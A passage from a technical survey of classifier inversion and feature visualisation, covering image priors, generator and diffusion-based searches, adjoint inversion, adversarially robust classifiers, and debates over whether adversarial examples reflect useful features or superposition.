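In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how well such priors work at different depths of a network. They divided a close copy of AlexNet into 20 successive operations. For each of 100 photographs not used in training, they recorded the activity after each operation and searched, starting from random noise, for an image that reproduced it. They added the sixth-power penalty and total variation to the squared error, and ran every search with three strengths of total variation, each ten times the one before.

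The table gives the remaining error for five of the 20 operations, as a percentage of the average distance between the activity vectors of two different photographs.

| Layer | Strength 0.5 | Strength 5 | Strength 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first convolution | 10.0 | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| third convolution | 14.5 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
| fifth convolution | 12.6 | 15.4 | 25.7 |
| first fully connected layer | 12.4 | 14.2 | 18.6 |
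| class scores | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 |

Making the penalty 100 times as strong quadrupled the error at the first layer but added only about three percentage points to the error at the class scores. This is probably because the first layer determines almost every pixel, so any smoothing moves the image away from the target. The 1,000 class scores leave most directions in input space free, so the search can smooth the image along those directions.

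Mahendran and Vedaldi chose a weak penalty for the early layers and a strong one for the late layers, partly by looking at the results. Inverting the first few layers recovered nearly the whole photograph, and all the convolutional layers gave a faithful but increasingly fuzzy version. The fully connected layers gave arrangements of parts that resembled the original without copying it. For example, a picture of a flamingo became several flamingos or parts of flamingos at different positions and sizes. Even the class scores preserved some recognisable elements.

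With a much weaker penalty, the inversions of the deep layers were still very accurate but hardly resembled natural images. So the smoothness in the published pictures came from the prior. The flamingo parts had to come from the network's activity, because total variation contains no information about birds.

Even with a prior, different random starts could produce different images. In their 2016 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted 24 photographs from 24 random starts each. The reconstructions of a given photograph differed, but their errors had a standard deviation of only about 0.02, except with the strongest prior. They also checked whether the network gave each reconstruction the same label as the original. With a suitable prior strength for each layer, the labels matched more than 80% of the time in most cases. Thirteen volunteers who compared pairs of reconstructions found those made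 with at least a weak prior easier to understand at every layer tested, and they preferred a strong prior for the deepest layers.

### Searching the codes of a generator

A smooth image can still look nothing like a photograph. The next step is to learn a prior from real pictures. With a model that gives the probability p(x) of any image, a search for class c can maximise

log p(x) + log p(c | x),

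where p(c | x) is the classifier's probability. By Bayes' rule, this sum equals log p(x | c) plus a constant, so the search looks for the most probable image of that class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note that a strong prior of this kind makes the class probability a principled thing to maximise, even though scores work better in unconstrained searches.

A simpler method is to search only among the images that a trained generator can draw. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a code y of 4,096 numbers into an image. Its makers had trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activity of a hidden layer in CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. During training, a second network tried to tell the reconstructions from real photographs, which pushed the generator towards realistic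 pictures. With both G and the classifier fixed, the search maximises

s(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where s is the class score. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the image, and from there through the generator to the code. The search also keeps each number in the code within the range that real photographs produce, which improved the images considerably.

The images were far more realistic than earlier ones, with coherent objects and natural colours. Generators trained on the activity of convolutional layers tended to produce repeated fragments, possibly because each number in such a code controls only a small area and nothing coordinates the numbers. Nguyen and colleagues chose the step size, the number of steps and λ by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable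 the image was.

Searching only the images a generator can produce narrows the choice but does not make it unique. A generator that takes codes of 4,096 numbers produces a set of images with at most 4,096 dimensions. If some of these images have the target score, the codes that give this score typically form a 4,095-dimensional surface. The restriction can also remove every solution, because the generator may be unable to produce any image that reaches an unusual target.

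Even an untrained generator can act as a prior. The deep image prior, which Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky introduced in 2018, feeds a fixed random input into a randomly initialized convolutional network and searches over the network's weights until the output image has the desired property. The layered convolutions produce smooth, self-similar shapes long before they produce noise. With enough steps they can produce noise too, so users often stop the search early. The prior comes from the network's structure and contains no information about specific objects such as cats or flamingos.

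Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, trained a generator for a different purpose, to show how varied the images behind one output can be. The generator learns only from the frozen classifier. For each image, they give it a random vector of class probabilities along with random noise. Four losses push the classifier's output towards that vector, encourage the classifier to predict the class with the vector's largest entry, and push the images in a batch to differ in the classifier's last hidden layers. They found that using a plain label instead of the vector, though simpler, led to less variety.

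On four sets of small images, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained the generator until the classifier gave more than 95% of its images the intended label. That figure counts only labels, so it doesn't measure how closely the outputs matched the full probability vectors. The images look unlike anything in the training data, and they activated different internal features from real images of the same class. Nguyen's generator has a similar form but, unlike this one, it learned from photographs and made the results look natural.

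### Diffusion models and multi-resolution search

Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, offer an even stronger prior. *DEXTER* (2025) keeps the weights of Stable Diffusion fixed and searches over the text prompt. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the prompt, and the loss falls as the classifier's chosen class or hidden unit responds more strongly to that image. A prompt can describe a dog on a lawn, but it can hardly specify the faint static that would raise the "dog" score most efficiently, so searching over prompts excludes nearly all adversarial-looking images.

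To visualise a feature of Stable Diffusion, Szokalski and Modrzejewski searched over the model's internal image code instead of its prompt. They started from a picture they had generated while artificially strengthening the feature, so it already showed that feature. This helps the search, but what appears in the result can also come from the starting picture.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) produces natural-looking images without a generator. It represents the image as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, all enlarged to full size, and adjusts every layer at once. A tanh keeps the pixel values in range. The search uses CLIP, a network that turns both images and texts into vectors of 512 numbers, and adjusts the image until its vector points in the same direction as that of a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland".

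A row of four pixels, with layers of one, two and four values, shows why the layers help. If the gradient for the pixels is 1, 1, 1, 1, the coarse value receives the sum of all four derivatives, each middle value receives the sum of two, and each fine value receives one. Every pixel therefore changes by 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 units. If the gradient is 1, 1, −1, −1, the coarse contributions cancel and each pixel changes by 3. If it is 1, −1, 1, −1, only the finest layer changes and each pixel changes by 1. The coarsest pattern therefore grows seven times as fast as the finest, much as in Fourier parameterisation.

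This doesn't rule out noise, because the finest layer can represent any image by itself. Fort and Whitaker also shifted the image by up to 56 pixels and added random noise at every step, and they report that neither the layers nor these random changes were enough alone. In their comparison, searching over plain pixels gave noise. Random changes and averaging over three CLIP networks gave some structure, and adding the layers gave a recognisable scene. The search took 100 steps. The strength of the waves in a generated image fell with frequency at about the same rate as in photographs.

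One unwanted solution was an image that spelled out the target text, which can match because CLIP responds to written words. Smoothness doesn't prevent this, so Fort and Whitaker had to push the image away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". They have no complete theory of why the method works, some CLIP networks gave poor images for no obvious reason, and most of the evidence is sample pictures. Because the target was a direction in CLIP's 512-number space, the experiments also don't show how well the method would match a given class score.

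### Reconstructing from the original's own derivatives

A 2026 comparison seems to show that the older methods perform far worse than a newer one. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, reconstructs a photograph from a classifier's deepest features without a search. The method runs the photograph through the network, then sends the resulting activity back through the derivatives of each stage, calculated at that photograph. Between stages, it rescales each channel and shifts it by a constant. It learns only these scales and shifts, by training on photographs to make the reconstruction match the original.

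The table gives results for ImageNet photographs and the ResNet-50 classifier. SSIM measures how similar two images are in local structure, and LPIPS measures how different they are according to a trained network. Both are multiplied by 100.

| Method | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| adjoint inversion | 41.7 | 43.0 |
| decoder trained to reverse the network | 15.9 | 89.3 |
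| search on a classifier trained to resist small changes | 7.6 | 105.2 |
| search by Mahendran and Vedaldi's method | 7.5 | 99.0 |
| derivatives without the correction | 4.8 | 109.5 |

The methods start with different information. Adjoint inversion uses derivatives from the original photograph's forward pass. These record which units were on and which position held the maximum in each max-pooling window, details that the layers discard. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search receives only the final features. In 2014, they drew the same distinction between their method and an earlier one that reuses such records. The earlier method shows how a network arrives at an output, while theirs shows what information the output preserves. The last row shows that the extra information isn't sufficient by itself, so the learned correction also matters.

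The measure also favours Shu's method. Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote in 2016 that they wanted a different image with the same features, not one resembling the original, so a low similarity score is not a failure by their standard. The classifier in the third row also has different weights from the others, so its features differ.

The ranking can even depend on the size at which the images are compared. For a ResNet-18 classifier and CIFAR-100 pictures enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, the trained decoder had an SSIM of 0.603 and adjoint inversion had 0.329. When Shu reduced the same outputs to 32 × 32 pixels, adjoint inversion scored higher, with 0.444 against the decoder's 0.275.

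The main limitation of adjoint inversion for the inverse problem is that it reconstructs an input the user already has. It can't produce an image from only a score of 10 for "cat", because it needs an image to compute the derivatives that it sends the signal through.

### How much of the image comes from the prior

As priors get stronger, the images look better but say less clearly what the classifier contributed. The linear case makes this exact. Let the classifier's weights be w, and let the prior be a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each pixel varies and which pixels vary together. The most probable image with a score of s is

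x = s Σw / (wᵀΣw).

The image shows the product Σw, and nobody can recover w from it without knowing Σ.

In the worked example, w is (2, −1), so the classifier gives the second pixel a weight of −1, and someone who wanted to fool the classifier could use that pixel. The prior that expects a black second pixel gives the image (1.096, −0.005), which would lead a person to conclude that the classifier ignores the second pixel. The image (0.879, −0.439) looks less natural but reveals the pixel's weight.

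A prior can also add content that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose the image has a third pixel that doesn't affect the score but has a correlation of 0.9 with the first pixel in photographs. The most probable image becomes (1.096, −0.005, 0.986), where the third pixel is nearly as bright as the first.

This weakens an argument that Nguyen and colleagues make for their generator. They suggest that if an image synthesised for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the classifier has learned to respond to grass. But the generator was trained on photographs in which lawn mowers often stand on grass, so it may add grass to any picture of a mower.

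They tested how far the generator determines the result. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For one network, the altered photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged; for another, their colour channels were swapped; and for the third, they were blurred. With the same generator, the search produced whole, sharp, naturally coloured objects for many of the ordinary classes, and cut-up, miscoloured or blurred ones for the altered classes.

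The search had not produced typical views for classes such as "school bus", where only 2% of the training photographs showed a typical view. In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues moved the typical photographs from five such classes into new classes and trained a network on the new set. The search then produced typical views for the new classes, including an entire bus with wheels and windows.

These tests show that the classifier can override the generator on large, consistent properties such as colour and layout. They don't show which of the two is responsible for the grass, because the generator and the classifier's training data both link mowers with grass. To separate the two, one would need to train a network on mowers without grass, or remove the grass from the picture and check whether the score falls.

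A simple prior makes it easier to tell whether a feature of the image came from the network or from the prior. Some of Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions had large green areas, and they could argue that the green probably came from the network because their prior treats all colour channels alike. Nobody can list a trained generator's biases in that way. The generator that Nguyen and colleagues used produced poor human and animal faces, so a poor face in one of its images is weak evidence that the classifier has not learned faces.

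The generator also makes classifiers harder to compare. It gave its best images for CaffeNet, whose features it had learned to invert, worse ones for GoogLeNet and the worst for ResNet-50, although both are more accurate than CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator suits networks similar to CaffeNet, or that the gradient degrades as it passes through deeper networks. If either explanation is right, the drop in quality is weak evidence of what GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 have learned.

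## Inverting classifiers trained to resist small changes

An alternative to adding an image prior to the search is to change the classifier. A robust classifier is trained to keep its prediction under small worst-case changes to the input. Plain gradient search on such a classifier, with no penalty or generator, often returns an image in which a person can recognise the class.

### Training on the worst nearby image

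Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the highest loss anywhere near it:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is a training image, y its correct label, δ a change to the pixels and ε the greatest length allowed for that change. For each image, an inner search takes a few gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. With seven inner steps, each update of the weights needs about eight backward passes instead of one.

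Mądry and colleagues justify this procedure with Danskin's theorem. If the inner search has found the worst change, then a step that lowers the loss on that changed image also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss, which networks with ReLU and max-pooling don't have, and the inner search may find only a local maximum. The method still worked reliably in their experiments.

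For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact formula. The worst change lowers the correct class's lead by ε‖w‖, where w is the list of weights, so the loss becomes

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖)),

with y equal to 1 or −1. Consider again the score 2x₁ − x₂ and training images whose second pixel is always black. Ordinary training leaves the second weight at −1, because a black pixel gives that weight no gradient. The new term, ε‖w‖, depends on the weight itself, so adversarial training shrinks the weight towards zero. If the weights become (2, 0), a search from (0, 0) for a probability of 0.9 ends at (1.10, 0), with the second pixel still black.

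### Predictive but fragile pixels

Adversarial training also reduces the weight of some pixels that help distinguish the classes. Suppose two-pixel images in one class average (1, 0.1) and those in the other average (−1, −0.1). The first and second pixels vary around these averages with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Either pixel alone identifies the class 84% of the time, and the two together do so 92% of the time. The most accurate classifier has weights proportional to (1, 10), but lowering the second pixel of the first class's average image by 0.2 moves that image to the classifier's decision boundary.

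Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, worked out what adversarial training does to a classifier of this type. For small enough ε, it acts as if a pixel with variance v had the larger variance

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ falls as ε grows. With λ = 10, the weights in the example become proportional to (0.84, 0.73). Lowering the second pixel by 0.2 now removes only 16% of the lead. The input gradient, which was 79° away from the line between the two class averages, is now 35° away, so following it looks more like moving from one class to the other. Accuracy falls from 92% to about 86%.

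Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give a more general account in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They split the input gradient into a part along the data manifold and an off-manifold part perpendicular to it. For very small random noise, the share of the output's variation that comes from off-manifold noise equals the off-manifold part's share of the gradient's squared length. If images vary only in the first pixel, both shares are 1/5 for weights (2, −1) and zero for weights (2, 0). A classifier that resists off-manifold noise therefore has a gradient along the manifold, and vice versa.

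This equivalence holds for any smooth function, so it doesn't explain why adversarial training produces such a classifier. The training penalises sensitivity in every direction equally, but Srinivas and colleagues point out that the classifier must also label real images correctly, which requires sensitivity in the directions that separate the classes. They tested three kinds of robust training and found that robustness off the manifold correlated well with how closely the input gradients resembled those of a generative model. More robustness isn't always better, since they describe an "excessive" regime as well as a weak one.

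### What the searches return

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, inverted robust and ordinary versions of ResNet-50. They trained the robust ones against changes of length up to ε = 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and seven inner steps of length 0.5. A change of length 3 to a 224 × 224 colour image averages about two of the 255 brightness steps per value. One pair of networks sorted images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and another used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of those classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

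They gave the network a target photograph and recorded the activity of the layer just before the class scores. They then took 10,000 gradient steps, starting from a different photograph or random noise, to match that activity. The search used no image prior, and its distance limit of 1,000 had no effect because no two images of this size are more than 388 apart.

The robust network's results resembled the target photograph in its main features but not in every detail. This held for different starting images and even for targets from classes absent from the training data. The ordinary network's results often looked more like the starting photograph than the target.

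Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the search could move from its starting photograph. On the ordinary network, the search could closely match the target's activity without moving far, but on the robust network it couldn't do so until the limit was much larger than the ε used in training. They also maximised the activation of single units in the same layer, using 200 steps and no prior. On the robust network, each unit gave the same recognisable pattern from different starts, and that pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

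In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) searched for images of a chosen class instead of images matching a photograph. They trained ResNet-50 with ε = 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet and 3 for ImageNet. To generate an image, they drew a starting image from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the class's training images, then took 60 gradient steps to lower the loss for that class.

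The generated images were varied and fairly realistic. On ImageNet they had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 332 for real images. This score is high when a standard classifier labels the images confidently and the labels vary. The robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with 36.0 against 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the two measures differ because their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other networks, including the one used to compute the Inception Score. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN had the higher Inception Score, 9.2 against 7.5 for the robust classifier.

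Much of the coarse colour and layout in these pictures can also come from the seed, because the ImageNet search could move a distance of at most 40 from it, an average of about 26 brightness steps per value. The method has no explicit image prior, but a seed fitted to photographs of the class partly acts as one.

### Many images still fit

Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its number of inputs or outputs. The layer that Engstrom and colleagues inverted has 2,048 units, so by the earlier count the preimage of its activity typically has at least 150,528 − 2,048 = 148,480 dimensions. For a single class score, the figure is still 150,527. Santurkar and colleagues relied on this freedom because they needed different seeds to produce different images of the same class.

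In the two-pixel example with weights (2, 0), every image with a first pixel of 1.10 reaches the target, whatever its second pixel. A search that starts at (0, 0.7) ends at (1.10, 0.7), because the gradient never changes the second pixel. So if a linear classifier's output doesn't depend on the noise in an image, the search leaves that noise in place. Yet Engstrom and colleagues got recognisable images by starting from random noise. Their deep network presumably still responded to the noise strongly enough for the search to remove it, though the linear argument doesn't explain why it would.

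The experiments show that gradient searches from these starting points usually end at recognisable images, but they don't rule out unrecognisable solutions. Adversarial training tests the network only near its training images, and most of input space is far from all of them.

### Information in unrecognisable images

Ilyas and colleagues argue that many of the noise-like patterns that robust training seems to remove are useful features, which predict the class in new photographs even though people don't notice them and a small change to the image can reverse them. The second pixel in the example with two class averages is such a feature.

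One of their tests used inversion to make training data. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they searched for another image with the same activity in a network's last hidden layer and gave it the original's correct label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on real photographs.

| Network inverted | Start of the search | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack (ε = 0.25) |
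|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | another photograph | 87.7% | 0.8% |
| ordinary | noise | 45.6% | 1.5% |
| robust | another photograph | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| robust | noise | 84.1% | 48.3% |

Ordinary training on the original photographs gives 95.3% accuracy on unmodified test images and 4.5% on adversarial ones. A new network trained on the images from the robust network was fairly robust without adversarial training, so the training data must be part of the cause of adversarial examples.

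The second row is the most relevant to inversion. Its images, made from noise using the ordinary network, did not resemble the originals, but a network trained on them classified real photographs correctly 45.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. An unrecognisable image can therefore contain information about a class. However, these searches matched a whole vector of activities from a real photograph, and an image that matches only one class score may contain much less.

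The better-known experiment used wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They chose the new class either at random or by always taking the next class in the list. The table shows how well new networks, trained only on these images, classified unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

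| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the stronger evidence. A network that learned from the visible objects would assign almost every test image to the next class. The CIFAR-10 network chose the correct class for 43.7% of the test images and the next class for only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the faint changes than on the objects. When Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with a robust network instead, the result reversed, with 5.8% of test images classified correctly and 65.5% assigned to the next class.

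### Objections and replies

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several responses that *Distill* published in August 2019, Goh asked whether the small changes had added faint versions of ordinary, visible features. A linear classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on real photographs after training on the random-label data, so part of that result comes from such features. After training on the fixed-rule data, it reached 6.8%, below chance, and Goh concluded that the fixed-rule result stands.

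Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify correctly from mislabelled images even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labelled with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. In another experiment, a network trained on pictures of clothing labelled by a digit classifier reached 91% accuracy on real digits. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on what the original network has learned, and that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this.

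Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The search raised the wrong class's score on one network while keeping the correct class on ten others trained separately. The original network misclassified 98.6% of the changed images, but a new network assigned the same wrong class to only 0.8%, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these images. The network trained on them classified only 2.5% of real photographs correctly and put 75.9% in the next class, because it had learned from the visible objects.

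Nakkiran also gave an example where the data contain no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a ResNet18 trained until it fitted nearly all the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had not meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the other causes would not be enough. They agreed with Wallace that a new network learns the old one's features, but said it learns the real classes this way only if those features are useful on real images. Nakkiran's examples support this, because a new network could not learn the real classes from them even though their labels also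 matched the original network's predictions.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) narrows the claim further by comparing four ways of training networks. Fragile features taken from ordinary classifiers were largely useless for networks that learn without labels, while robust features remained useful. The paper calls the fragile features shortcuts specific to one style of training. People may also partly perceive these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed a computer's label for most adversarial images at rates well above chance.

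An ordinarily trained classifier's input gradient can combine features that predict the class in real photographs with quirks of that network. A search that follows the gradient will add both to the image.

### Features that share units

A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by storing each feature as a direction in its activity and letting the directions overlap. The overlaps rarely cause trouble in photographs because few features are active in any one of them, but a search can exploit the overlaps by changing many features slightly. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, changing each of them by 0.05 with the right sign raises the "cat" reading by 0.5. The resulting image contains a little of many unrelated things, which might look like noise.

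In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in small networks that store 100 features in 20 units. Networks whose features overlapped more were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. They could not measure overlap directly in ResNet18, so they trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks. Adversarial images also activated more features than ordinary ones, about 351 compared with 126 in the last stage.

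Gorton and Lewis consider superposition a major cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. They acknowledge that their evidence from ResNet18 is indirect. Activity that varies in fewer directions is also easier to reconstruct, whether or not any features overlap.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more limited claim that overlap is sufficient but not necessary to cause the problem. They trained linear networks to represent many classes in a narrow layer, then used the class directions to calculate the most effective change to an input. Real attacks matched the calculation with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This is weaker support than it seems, because the calculated change is the input gradient of the difference between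 two scores, which an attack would follow with or without overlap. Their transfer result is stronger evidence, since the share of attacks that transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike. They also found the predicted structure in vision transformers with an added narrow layer.

The data manifold and shared-unit explanations can both be true of the same classifier. Srinivas and colleagues describe where the gradient points among possible images, and Gorton and Lewis describe what inside the network might make it point there. But superposition can't be the only cause, because the classifier 2x₁ − x₂ has a weight on a pixel that is always black and has no features in superposition. Nakkiran's example with black and white squares doesn't need superposition either.

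### The cost in accuracy

Robust training still tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, and Gorton and Lewis list this among the facts that a theory of adversarial examples should explain. The size of the drop depends on the task and on ε. Ilyas and colleagues reported the CIFAR-10 figures below, and Engstrom and colleagues reported those for the other two datasets. All the figures are for ResNet-50 networks from 2019 and are a poor guide to the exact gap in newer networks.

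| Dataset | ε | Ordinary network | Robust network | Ordinary, under attack | Robust, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.0% | 70.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 3 | 98.0% | 92.4% | 4.7% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.1% | 57.9% | 0.1% | 35.2% |

Accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on the two easier tasks and 18 on ImageNet. The robust network that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate their ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate, so a classifier can produce convincing pictures even if it classifies images poorly.

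Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause, robustness requires giving up some of the network's capacity. Ilyas and colleagues show that fragile features make the most accurate classifier vulnerable in some problems, but they also describe one in which robust training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier. Training with a smaller ε is a practical compromise. *MAGIC* (2022) generates images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, which is trained against only very small changes and remains highly accurate.

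### Whose features the images show

Inverting a robust classifier is not a reliable way to explain an ordinary one, even if they share an architecture and training data, because the two have different weights and use different features. In the example with two class averages, the ordinary classifier weights the second pixel ten times as heavily as the first, while the robust one weights it slightly less than the first. An image from the robust classifier would not show the ordinary one's heavy reliance on the second pixel, which makes it easy to fool. On ImageNet, the accuracies above mean that the two networks disagree on at least 18% of the test images.

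Engstrom and colleagues say that their pictures come entirely from the model, because the search adds no prior. This is true of the robust model, apart from whatever remains of the starting image. The preference for features that people recognise came from training, when the researchers chose which changes the network should ignore. Ilyas and colleagues conclude more generally that as long as a classifier relies on features people can't see, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier.

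The pictures can still reveal faults in the robust classifier. Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras even when each pixel was changed by up to a fixed amount, then used it to turn zebras into horses in photographs. The results were implausible, apparently because the classifier had learned to associate horses with blue sky.

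## What an inverted image says about the classifier

An image returned by a search with a score of 10 for "cat" proves that the network, with its current weights, gives that particular image that score. This is true regardless of which prior the search used or where it started. Anyone can confirm the score by running the saved file through the network. The check is worthwhile because rounding the pixels to whole numbers can change the score.

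An inverted image is a single example, so it can disprove a general claim about the classifier but can't establish one. A square of static that scores 10 shows that pictures of cats aren't the only images that score that high, but the image with whiskers doesn't show that a picture needs whiskers to score 10. People who study inverted images usually want to conclude more. They may infer that no different image would score as high, that the image shows what "cat" means to the network, or that the network relies on the same features when it classifies photographs. Each of these inferences can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

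### Would a different image do as well?

Some other image nearly always gets the same score as the inverted image, if only because changes in the network's null space leave every score unchanged. A more useful question is whether images that look like different things can get the same score.

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) explains why one image can't show which changes to the input leave a response the same, using two types of cell from the brain's visual cortex. Both respond to stripes of a certain width and angle. A simple cell responds only when the stripes are in the right position, while a complex cell responds wherever they are. If the phase φ is how far the stripes have shifted within one cycle, a simple cell's response is roughly max(0, cos φ), and an ideal complex cell's is cos²φ + sin²φ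 = 1. Maximising either response gives a picture of stripes. Shifting those stripes by half a cycle lowers the simple cell's response from 1 to 0 and leaves the complex cell's at 1, but the two pictures don't show this difference.

Repeating the search from random starts helps less than one might expect. In a more realistic model of a complex cell, the response varies a little with position but stays above 80% of its maximum. There is then one best position, and four of six searches ended there. Cadena and colleagues therefore searched for several images at once, maximising

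Σᵢ y(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ minᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where y is the unit's activation, P is the probability of the image under a model of natural images, and d is the distance between two images, measured in the activity of the layer below. The last term rewards only the distance between the two most similar images. An average would not guarantee coverage. If three images of stripes have one phase and three have the opposite phase, their average phase difference is 108°, exactly the same as for six evenly spread images. The smallest difference is 0° in the first case and 60° in the second.

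They applied this to the early and middle layers of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, and for each unit chose the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of its maximum. In one layer of 256 units, the smallest distance between images at least doubled for every unit and increased up to 100-fold for some. The images varied much less for units in a network with random weights, so training had produced most of the variety. Some units responded to a texture in any position, while others responded to a shape only in a fixed place, even if its colour or size changed. The corresponding layers of ResNet-50 had far fewer units of the first type, which could not have been seen from single images.

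Images that score highly for the same class can vary even more. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten groups by the activity they produced in the last hidden layer of a network similar to AlexNet. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group and started a search from each average. For "grocery store", the searches produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. For "bell pepper", they produced red, yellow and green peppers, singly and in groups.

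These pictures show that several kinds of image can get a high score for the same class, but the number of kinds is arbitrary because the researchers chose ten groups by hand. The averages used as starting images also supplied much of the colour and layout, so the variety comes partly from them. Even so, some searches ended with a different kind of image from the one they started with. One started from a stuffed pepper and produced a whole one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, but also that a wider range of starting images may simply lead to whole peppers. We can't tell from the picture which explanation is right.

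A reward for variety can also introduce differences unrelated to the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used such a reward and warn that it can add unrelated features such as eyes.

If a diversity search finds two dissimilar images that reach the target score, any feature missing from one of them is unnecessary for that score. If every search returns the same kind of image, other kinds that reach it may still exist. A feature that all the images share may also be unnecessary, since the prior or the search method could have put it there.

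### What the class means to the network

The phrase "what 'cat' means to the network" is vague, but any testable version must describe how the cat score varies across many images. An image that maximises the score shows one extreme of that variation.

Consider two scores for images with two pixels between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and g(x) = 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂.

The functions f and g both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so searching for the highest- and lowest-scoring images gives the same results for each. But the image (1, 0) scores 0.5 on f and 0.99 on g. If g's weights were swapped, the same image would score 0.01 on g.

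*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. For neural networks in general, knowing the images with the highest and lowest activation, and both values, does not guarantee a better prediction for a new image than the midpoint between the two values. It doesn't even guarantee a correct answer about which of the two values the new image's activation is closer to. Knowing that the function is convex, or that it never falls as a pixel gets brighter, doesn't help.

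The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that predictions from such images are usually bad. It also covers only extremes, and matching an intermediate target can reveal more. A plain gradient search from (0, 0) for a score of 0.5 ends at (0.5, 0.5) for f and at about (0.505, 0.005) for g, because the search changes each input in proportion to its weight. In a deep network, the gradient's direction varies across the input space, so the result describes only the region the search passed through.

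### Does the network use the same features on photographs?

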